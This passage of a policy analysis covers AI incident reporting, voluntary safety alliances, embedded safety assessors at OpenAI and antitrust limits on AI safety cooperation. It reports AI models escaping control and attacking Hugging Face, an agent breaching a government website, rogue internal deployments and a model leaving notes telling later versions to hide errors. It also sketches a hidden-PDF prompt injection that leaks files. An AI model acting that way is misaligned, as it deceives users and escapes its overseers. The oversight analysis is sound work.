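The July escape of OpenAI's models does not fit these categories well, because the models carried out the attack and the threats category covers attacks on models. OpenAI could have shared the episode as evidence of a dangerous cyber capability, but that would have helped the other laboratories more than the victim, Hugging Face, which is not a member. SAFE's draft handles this better because it makes warning the victim the first duty.

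The Forum's narrowness also has advantages. Engineers at a few companies with similar models can discuss a new jailbreak in detail without giving it to attackers, and they need less explanation than a bank would. The slides say the Forum has no part in mandatory incident reporting, and advise against designing information sharing so that it accidentally triggers a legal duty to report. A laboratory would probably send fewer technical messages if it expected all of them to reach a regulator.

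Both schemes depend on the company where something went wrong or where someone found a flaw. FLARE-AI, a common reporting form that appeared in June 2026, is for outside researchers. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, written by the form's creators, says that even experienced researchers often do not know where to send a report. It adds that organisations ask for different information, use incompatible categories of harm and have different rules on what they may share, so researchers have to distribute reports themselves and many jailbreaks end up on social media instead.

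Suppose a researcher discovers that a sentence hidden in a PDF makes four companies' agents reveal private files. A common form would let her write one description for all four companies. Otherwise she may have to find four inboxes and describe the flaw in four ways, and the last company to hear about it would stay exposed the longest. She doesn't need any company's permission to report the flaw, but she can't see the internal logs that SAFE calls for, so she may not know why the attack works.

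These channels cover different failures, which is a strong reason to have several. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a proposal from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports, and reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. SAFE and the Forum supply the voluntary part, and FLARE-AI lets outsiders contribute. None of them requires reports from companies that have not joined any such scheme.

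### Would companies report their own failures?

The main objection to SAFE is that a company's evidence can be used against it. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. TinyFish points out that a victim's lawyer could request the records a member preserves for SAFE. Even if the company sent those records to SAFE in confidence, a court could still order it to hand over its own copy.

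This objection is stronger for near misses than for serious breaches. After a serious breach, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve the relevant evidence anyway, so SAFE would add little to its legal exposure. But if the garage never learned of the failed login, nobody would sue, and the insurer could let its logs expire. Reporting the attempt would create a detailed record of the insurer's carelessness. The legal risk may therefore discourage the reports that Krell considers most valuable.

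The Alliance is relying on the habits of the security industry, where companies have long exchanged information about attackers. Those habits are weak evidence that companies will be willing to share SAFE reports, because a company that shares a hacker's methods is usually describing what someone else did to it, while a SAFE report would often describe what the company's own agent did to others.

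Rivals might also learn from the prompts and traces in a report how a company built its agent and what its customers use it for. Red Hat, which helped draft SAFE, replies that neutral sharing without blame benefits everyone, because tools and defences improve faster. That is probably true of the industry as a whole, but Red Hat has less to lose than most companies, since much of its software is already public.

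A company may have no reason to report an incident even when its report would help other members. Suppose a report would save each of 100 other members $20,000, or $2 million in total, but would raise the reporting company's chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit by two percentage points, at an expected cost of $200,000. The report is worth ten times what it costs, but the reporting company pays the whole cost and receives none of the $2 million. It benefits from other members' reports whether or not it files its own.

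ASRS deals with this problem by offering pilots protection from a penalty in return for a report. SAFE could share its findings only with members that contribute, but it would have trouble telling a member with no near misses from one that hid them. A legal safe harbour would directly reduce the risks of reporting, but it would need a change in the law, because no private exchange can waive a victim's right to sue. A law could also make reports compulsory while keeping them confidential. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the enforcement of reporting and the anonymity of reporters as separate choices.

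Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of Mitiga, thinks SAFE can work only if its purpose is learning rather than disclosure. He says disclosure rules, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's four-day deadline, encourage companies to reveal the minimum. He wants engineers rather than lawyers to lead the discussion. But SAFE's own first report is due within four business days, and without legal protection a company's lawyers will probably want to read it first.

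What companies have published so far suggests that they do disclose failures, but slowly and with large gaps. The security company Manifold collected 59 public reports of agents that had done harm their operators did not intend. The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the results:

- The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days.
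- Only 24% of the reports, about 14, fully disclosed the root cause.
- Only 12%, about seven, named the exact model and version.

These figures exclude incidents that companies kept secret. They also come from public statements, and companies might disclose more to a confidential exchange. Still, they support the Alliance's claim that present arrangements give others too little to learn from.

The effect of a reporting deadline depends heavily on when it starts, as the OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health statistics website shows. The breach took place in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. OpenAI identified it in August, while reviewing 50 petabytes of data after the Hugging Face incident, and told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. If SAFE's deadlines had applied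 from the moment of identification, they would have removed most of the delay of at least ten days between identification and notification, but they would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI knew about the breach.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, admitted in October that the company should have been much faster. He said it now contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is confident that an incident has occurred. This leaves OpenAI to judge when it is confident enough, while SAFE's 72-hour deadline for customers would apply to any "credible" exposure of their data. Lehane noted that some governments want a thorough analysis first and others want to hear at once. He supported setting rules through legislation or regulation, but did not commit OpenAI to a deadline and said it was waiting to see whether Singapore's government would set one.

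## What a voluntary platform can guarantee

OpenAI can wait for a government to set its reporting deadline because nobody else can impose one. Members of the Alliance are similarly free. Bluewin noted at the launch that joining creates no legally binding obligations. At the Prague conference in October, someone asked Nvidia's Mark Weatherford whether the Alliance was only a symbolic gesture by companies that would not share information with rivals. According to Tech.eu, he said the Alliance's success depended on the people taking part, admitted that some companies would always ask whether sharing was good for them, and pointed to the large number of participants.

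A long list of members shows that companies want to be associated with the Alliance, but not that their AI systems have become safer. People who say a shared tool "works" may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The tool exists | Code that outsiders can download and run | A press release |
| It works as specified | A written specification, with proofs or tests by people who did not build it | A demonstration by its maker |
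| Members use it correctly | Inspections of settings and logs at a sample of members | Membership lists and download counts |
| Overall risk falls | Rates of harm over time, for users and for similar non-users | Fewer reported incidents |

The Alliance can easily prove that most of its donated tools exist. Showing that they work is harder, though one component, Cedar, sets a good example with its proofs and millions of random tests. Outsiders also need to test the version that people will use. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed the fix, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could not verify the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

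Checking whether members use a tool correctly requires inspecting their systems. Suppose inspectors visited ten randomly chosen members of a 120-member platform and found every sandbox properly configured. By the same arithmetic that applies to clean test results, about a quarter of all members could still have bad settings. The settings might also change the day after the visit. The inspections would still provide better evidence of correct use than the signatures of all 120 members.

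The claim that overall risk has fallen is the hardest to test, because the number of reported incidents can move in the opposite direction from risk. If reports rose from 50 to 80 a year while agents carried out three times as many tasks, reports per task would have fallen by almost half. A drop in reports could mean that agents behave better or that lawyers have become more cautious about reporting.

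Incident counts are even less informative about rare disasters. If a disaster had a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of three years without one would be 73%. If a platform halved the annual risk, that chance would rise only to 86%. Three years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the platform had worked.

### A rough estimate of the risk removed

A simple formula shows how far a successful platform could reduce risk:

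risk removed = adoption × coverage × effectiveness

Adoption is the share of total risk that comes from developers who use the tools. Coverage is the share of those developers' risk that comes from dangers the tools address, and effectiveness is the share of that covered risk which the tools remove. Suppose the three figures are 70%, 60% and 80%. The platform then removes

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.336,

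or about 34% of the total risk. Each figure sounds respectable, but two thirds of the risk remains. If the underlying risk grew by half over the same period, because models became more capable or more people used them, total risk would end up almost exactly where it began.

Nobody has measured these three quantities for the Alliance, so the result is only an illustration, but the formula is still useful for deciding what to improve. Perfect tools would raise the total from 34% to 42%, universal adoption to 48%, and complete coverage to 56%. In this example, a platform would gain more by addressing new dangers than by perfecting the tools it already has.

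Adoption has to be weighted by risk because some developers are more dangerous than others. Suppose one of 100 companies accounts for half of the total risk and the other 99 share the rest equally. If those 99 adopt the tools, 99% of companies have joined, but risk-weighted adoption is only 50%. With the same coverage and effectiveness, the platform removes 24% of the total risk. If the last company also joined, the platform would remove another 24%.

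If frontier models carry much of the risk, the absence of Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI from the Alliance matters more than the hundreds of applicants waiting to join. But membership doesn't show whether a company uses the tools. Anthropic has connected its agent service to OpenShell without joining, and a member can donate one tool and use none of the others.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that a danger blocked in one place does not reappear elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable for accidents. A sandbox that stops one company's agent from deleting files doesn't make another company's agent more likely to delete them. But a criminal turned away by one provider can try another. If half of the criminals stopped by the tools succeeded elsewhere, the platform would remove about 17% of the risk of misuse instead of 34%.

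Companies may also apply the tools least thoroughly to the work that most needs them, such as a risky experiment that the tools would interrupt. The estimate further assumes that better tools do not lead companies to build or release more dangerous models sooner.

### Safeguards on released weights

Open-weight models are the hardest case for any platform because anyone who wants to misuse one can also turn off its safeguards. In August 2025 OpenAI was running a contest with $500,000 in prizes for finding new vulnerabilities in two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Weedon (2025) pointed out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that releasing the models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence meant OpenAI could no longer enforce safeguards or revoke access if harm emerged.

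Suppose a contestant finds a sentence that makes a model explain how to attack a power station. If the model is closed, the developer can block the sentence on its own servers, which protects every later conversation. With an open-weight model, the developer can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. Careful companies will probably switch, but someone who wants the instructions will keep the old file and can make any number of copies.

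A stricter licence would help only a little. It could forbid removing the safeguards, but the developer would have to find violators and sue them, perhaps in another country. A website such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which makes the file harder to find, but it cannot delete copies from other people's disks. Cloud companies can refuse to run a model if they recognise it. None of these measures affects a person who already has the weights and a powerful enough computer.

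Counting compliant users is therefore as misleading as counting members. If 10,000 organisations download a model and 9,990 keep its safeguards, 99.9% have complied. But if the other ten are the only ones that intend to cause harm, the safeguards have removed almost none of the risk of deliberate misuse. The safeguards still help prevent accidents, because an honest company has no reason to remove a filter that stops its own agent from leaking customer data.

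The lack of control over downloaded models also has benefits. No provider can withdraw one from a hospital that depends on it or block an investigator's requests, as happened to Hugging Face in July. However, releasing weights is irreversible, so the most valuable checks happen before release. A platform can recommend these checks to its members, but it cannot make a developer outside the platform wait for the results.

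### Lessons from chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried to improve safety through voluntary schemes, with very different results. In December 1984, a leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association of American chemical makers later introduced Responsible Care, which required members to promise to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. In the programme's first decade, the association required no outside inspections and had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

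In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They compared the toxic emissions each facility had to report to the government with those of facilities of similar size in the same line of business. Firms with worse records were more likely to join the self-regulation program, and participants then improved more slowly than the rest.

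Emissions were falling across the industry at the time, so a participating firm could truthfully say that it had become cleaner since joining. Only a comparison with firms that had not joined showed that the programme was a poor explanation for the improvement. The Alliance could also mistake an industry-wide trend for its own effect if it published its members' improvement without comparing it with that of non-members.

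Firms that joined may have had harder problems to solve, which would make the comparison unfair. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) used statistical methods meant to correct for this and found that participation raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%. Their companion study found that participation reduced industrial accidents by roughly two thirds. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the firm's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, they will make good use of tools that protect their own systems and be less careful with tools that mainly protect other people.

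The American nuclear industry built a much stronger scheme. Reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other operators visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. INPO discusses the grades in front of the industry's chief executives, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

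Joseph Rees named his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, after the motive. Operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. Federal law also gives them a direct financial interest in one another's safety. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator has to contribute, and the limit is more than $100 million per reactor.

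Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. INPO probably contributed to the drop, but its share is impossible to determine. All operators joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, tightened its own rules over the same period.

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relied on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board of directors, and senior executives left. INPO's criticism had more force once the commission had shown that it could stop the plant.

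In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI developers, covering subjects such as outside testing, information sharing and the protection of model weights. By mid-2024, sixteen companies had signed, including Nvidia. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric for the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

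These scores measure disclosure, so they may understate what companies do. A company might guard its weights well and keep its methods secret to avoid helping thieves. But outsiders then can't distinguish it from a company that does nothing, and the commitments gave nobody the right to inspect.

| Scheme | Outside inspection | Penalty for poor performance | Who pays for another member's failure | Result |
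|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in its first decade | Not required | None explicit | No shared liability | Slower improvement in emissions, but fewer accidents |
| INPO | Regular visits by teams with staff from other operators | Poor grades shown to peers, higher premiums, a regulator that can close plants | All operators, by law | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns |
| White House commitments of 2023 | None | None | No shared liability | Average disclosure score of just over half |
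| Open Secure AI Alliance | None announced | None announced | No shared liability | No measurements so far |

The Alliance currently resembles Responsible Care more than INPO. It could add inspections without a new law, for example by requiring members to let outsiders examine a sample of their agents' logs. It could also expel members that refuse, but they would lose little beyond their listing on the Alliance's website because most of its tools are open.

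Shared liability would be much harder to arrange. If 120 members split a $600 million loss equally, each would pay $5 million and would have good reason to ask how the others run their agents. A bank with a few low-risk agents would probably leave before agreeing to insure a frontier developer. Nuclear operators cannot leave in the same way, because the law applies to anyone who runs a reactor.

For now, liability for AI incidents falls on individual companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A win for the state could make every developer more careful, but it would not give other companies the right to inspect OpenAI.

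Reactors are also easier to inspect than AI systems. They stay in one place and change slowly, while a developer may train, alter and run many versions of a model between two visits. AI inspectors therefore need access to records of what the developer did between visits.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The AI industry's closest equivalent to INPO's visits is the embedded assessor, an outside researcher who works inside a company and examines its models and safety practices. The case for embedding rests partly on the Hugging Face incident in July. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly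 works against its developers.

Outsiders had also worked under tight restrictions. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. But for the earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and editorial independence than it had in previous work of this kind. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without their operators' authorisation, but could not have made them very robust.

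Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit worked on site for six days in total to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered markedly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

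In September, after Anthropic had pledged to admit embedded evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". GovAI, an AI policy research group, set out what this should involve in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September. It recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would cover the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors the next day, which included time to fix problems before publication.

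OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; code, training data and intermediate versions of models | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
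| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own platform | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its attempts and monitoring records | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; several models, including at least one used only internally | No public results on internal-only models |

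Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. It can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward, so METR's run is a sensible one to examine. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it has preliminarily agreed with OpenAI on a second assessment, which would cover the monitors meant to catch bad behaviour. Apollo's question also has a recent precedent. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave notes advising later versions to hide errors from users.

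This is far more than outsiders had in August. If Apollo's six researchers work full time for four months, they will spend roughly 480 working days at OpenAI, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The assessors also have more freedom to publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can conclude.

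The rule on conversations with employees is more troublesome. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, the terms allow Apollo to say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means the public might learn that something is missing without learning what it is.

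Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually frank account of the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can request redactions. Disputes can go as far as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It also cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because one of the main reasons for putting assessors inside the company is that models outsiders cannot test may be dangerous.

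Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an inspector has a conflict of interest when the company it inspects may want to buy it, and readers of its findings should know about that.

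Critics focused on the gap between the terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If other employees approach Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

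Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, accused the company of quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise". By then, OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors could investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own announcements also describe these restrictions.

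OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September agreement in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

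Some of the restrictions are reasonable. OpenAI has to keep its weights and trade secrets safe, and any employer would vet anyone who asked to see them. The restrictions on conversations are harder to defend, because one team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor who could read internal messages might have come across that discovery by chance, but one who has to request each interview needs to know whom to ask for.

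OpenAI could ignore the assessors' results even if they had unrestricted access. The assessors can test whether its safeguards work and whether staff use them properly, but none of the published terms lets them delay a training run or a release. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She called for mandatory repairs, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and clearly assigned responsibilities. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

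A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require frontier developers to have embedded evaluators, and OpenAI supports it. A legal duty would stop a company from ending the arrangement after a bad report. Until there is such a duty, outsiders will have to judge OpenAI partly by the access it refuses. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

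## Competition law and the commercial interests of members

Embedded assessment is the legally easy part of Amodei's programme, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis of his September essay by the law firm Holland & Knight, because OpenAI could admit Apollo, METR and the other assessors without asking any competitor. The difficulties start when competitors make promises to one another. Two American AI companies can build a sandbox together with little legal risk, but they may be breaking the law if they agree on when to train their next models.

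### Agreements that courts ban outright

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between businesses "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court applies the section only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as unreasonable *per se*, meaning that nobody has to prove harm. Two bakeries that agree to bake fewer loaves break the law even if the price of bread doesn't rise. For most other agreements, courts use the *rule of reason* and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. If the same bakeries bought an oven together, a court would ask whether the oven cut their costs and whether they had used the partnership to agree on prices.

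A criminal conviction under competition law can cost a company $100 million and send an executive to prison for ten years. Customers and competitors who lost money can also sue for three times their loss.

Wanting to improve safety is a weak defence for restricting competition. In the 1970s a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because a trade association may not decide that competition itself is dangerous. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling may prevent the authorities from accepting safer AI as a justification for reduced competition.

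Joint safety tools mostly avoid problems with competition law because the companies that share them still compete to build better models. A shared scanner also gives customers something they didn't have before. A joint slowdown, by contrast, takes away models that customers would have bought, and the only benefit the companies can point to is a lower risk of harm.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and has since widened, gives joint research extra protection. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing, anyone who later sues them over the venture can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times that loss. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research, so it would probably not cover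 a promise to delay each company's own training runs.

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on how the Union functions does a similar job to Section 1. The European Commission can condemn the worst agreements "by object", without proving their effects. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are fairly relaxed about shared standards. A standard will normally be lawful if

- anyone can take part in setting it,
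- the procedure is transparent,
- nobody has to comply with it, and
- anyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A standard that fails one of these conditions may still be lawful, but the companies then have to examine its effects on the market.

### A test suite, an incident list and a delay

| Conduct | United States | European Union | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
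| Shared test suite | Rule of reason | Normally lawful if it meets the four conditions | Agreeing to shut out models that fail |
| Shared incident list | Rule of reason, with an exemption for some cyber-threat data | Depends on what the companies exchange | Including release dates, customers or costs |
| Agreement to delay training | May be illegal *per se*; lawyers disagree | Could be a restriction by object | Setting a general date unconnected to a particular danger |

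Model Risk Bench meets most of the European conditions. Anyone can download it, and no developer has to use it. It is weakest on participation, because Microsoft and Nvidia settled the list of risks before outsiders could propose changes. That alone is unlikely to be illegal while developers can choose other tests, but this would change if the large cloud companies agreed to host only models that passed. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company helping to set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model reaches the market.

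The legality of an incident list depends on what the reports contain. In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US competition law, said that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts such information with prices, costs, customers and strategic plans, which companies should keep to themselves.

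SAFE would have to separate safety information from commercially sensitive information. Competitors would learn almost nothing about a company's business from a report that its agent found a password in an old email and used it. If the report also included the fact that the agent runs on an unreleased model due in March, they would learn when to expect a rival product. SAFE's analysts could remove such details before circulating the report.

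Recent cases on pricing software suggest that courts will take information sharing between competitors seriously. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two appeal rulings that depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. SAFE would pool such information by design, though about failures rather than prices. The firm adds that European authorities can act against an exchange of information even without a formal agreement between the companies.

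Some exchanges also protect participants' income. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Preventing copying may well improve security, but it also holds back cheaper competitors. Omeed Assefi, who then ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, would not discuss the case but said his staff monitored collaboration in AI.

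An agreement to delay training is much riskier. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other not to start training a larger model before April, customers would wait longer for better models, and neither company would fear losing them to the other. Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument would be unlikely to justify the agreement if a court classified it as a plain restriction of output.

Other lawyers are more hopeful. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, who argues that preventing a catastrophe eventually increases output. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the laboratories chose their words badly and could have emphasised writing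 safety procedures together, with slower releases only a consequence.

Lawrence's argument works best for a short pause with a specific purpose. If two companies found the same flaw in their sandboxes and both stopped training for three weeks while their engineers fixed it, the pause would be part of a joint repair. The argument is weaker for a promise not to train before April, because that promise isn't part of a joint project.

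Competition law allows each company to slow down on its own. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run and OpenAI's delays are lawful if each company decided independently. A chief executive who publicly promises to wait if a named competitor does the same takes a greater legal risk, because the FTC has long treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepts it.

A government can impose the same delay without this problem. If Congress enacted Amodei's waiting period, the companies would be obeying a law rather than following an agreement with each other. They could also lobby for it together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not generally forbid competitors from jointly petitioning the government. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, argues that people would also have less cause to suspect the industry of serving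 itself if a government called for the slowdown.

### The law on cyber threats and the request for an exemption

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further than the 2014 statement. It exempts companies from the antitrust laws when they exchange technical signs of an attack, or measures against it, for cybersecurity purposes. It also limits other lawsuits over these exchanges. It does not protect price fixing or the sharing of plans about future competition.

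As of early December 2026, the law was due to expire on 11 December, after earlier extensions (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). The House of Representatives had passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

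Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reported that the deadline coincides with one for funding the government, which Congress had not resolved either. If the law lapsed, companies could still rely on the 2014 statement, but it only describes how two agencies will use their powers and does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments.

Even if Congress renews the law, it will cover only some AI incidents. An agent that breaks into a garage's website produces the kind of technical evidence the law covers. But an agent that writes a false summary of an insurance claim has not attacked anyone, so a report about it would probably fall outside the exemption.

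Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an antitrust exemption for AI. It would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured the text's inclusion in defence legislation earlier in the year. At the start of December, Congress was still negotiating the final bill. As described, the exemption would allow companies to discuss dangers but would not give them the right to agree on a delay.

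The companies' own wishes are less clear. Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September that his company didn't need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The law already allows most such conversations, so only the broad exemption would change much.

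Current and former US antitrust officials have been skeptical of antitrust exemptions for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies request new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He suspects the companies want barriers against new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

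The Justice Department was more accommodating. In September its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, said the government was considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that he offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern, but said none had asked. Companies can also ask the department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. SAFE's organisers could submit their draft for such a review before anyone files a report.

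Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted guidance of this kind rather than an exemption. One practical reason is that the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the agencies were still preparing a replacement in July 2026, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). Guidance is also easier to correct than a statute if it turns out to protect the wrong conduct.

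### The carmakers that shared their research

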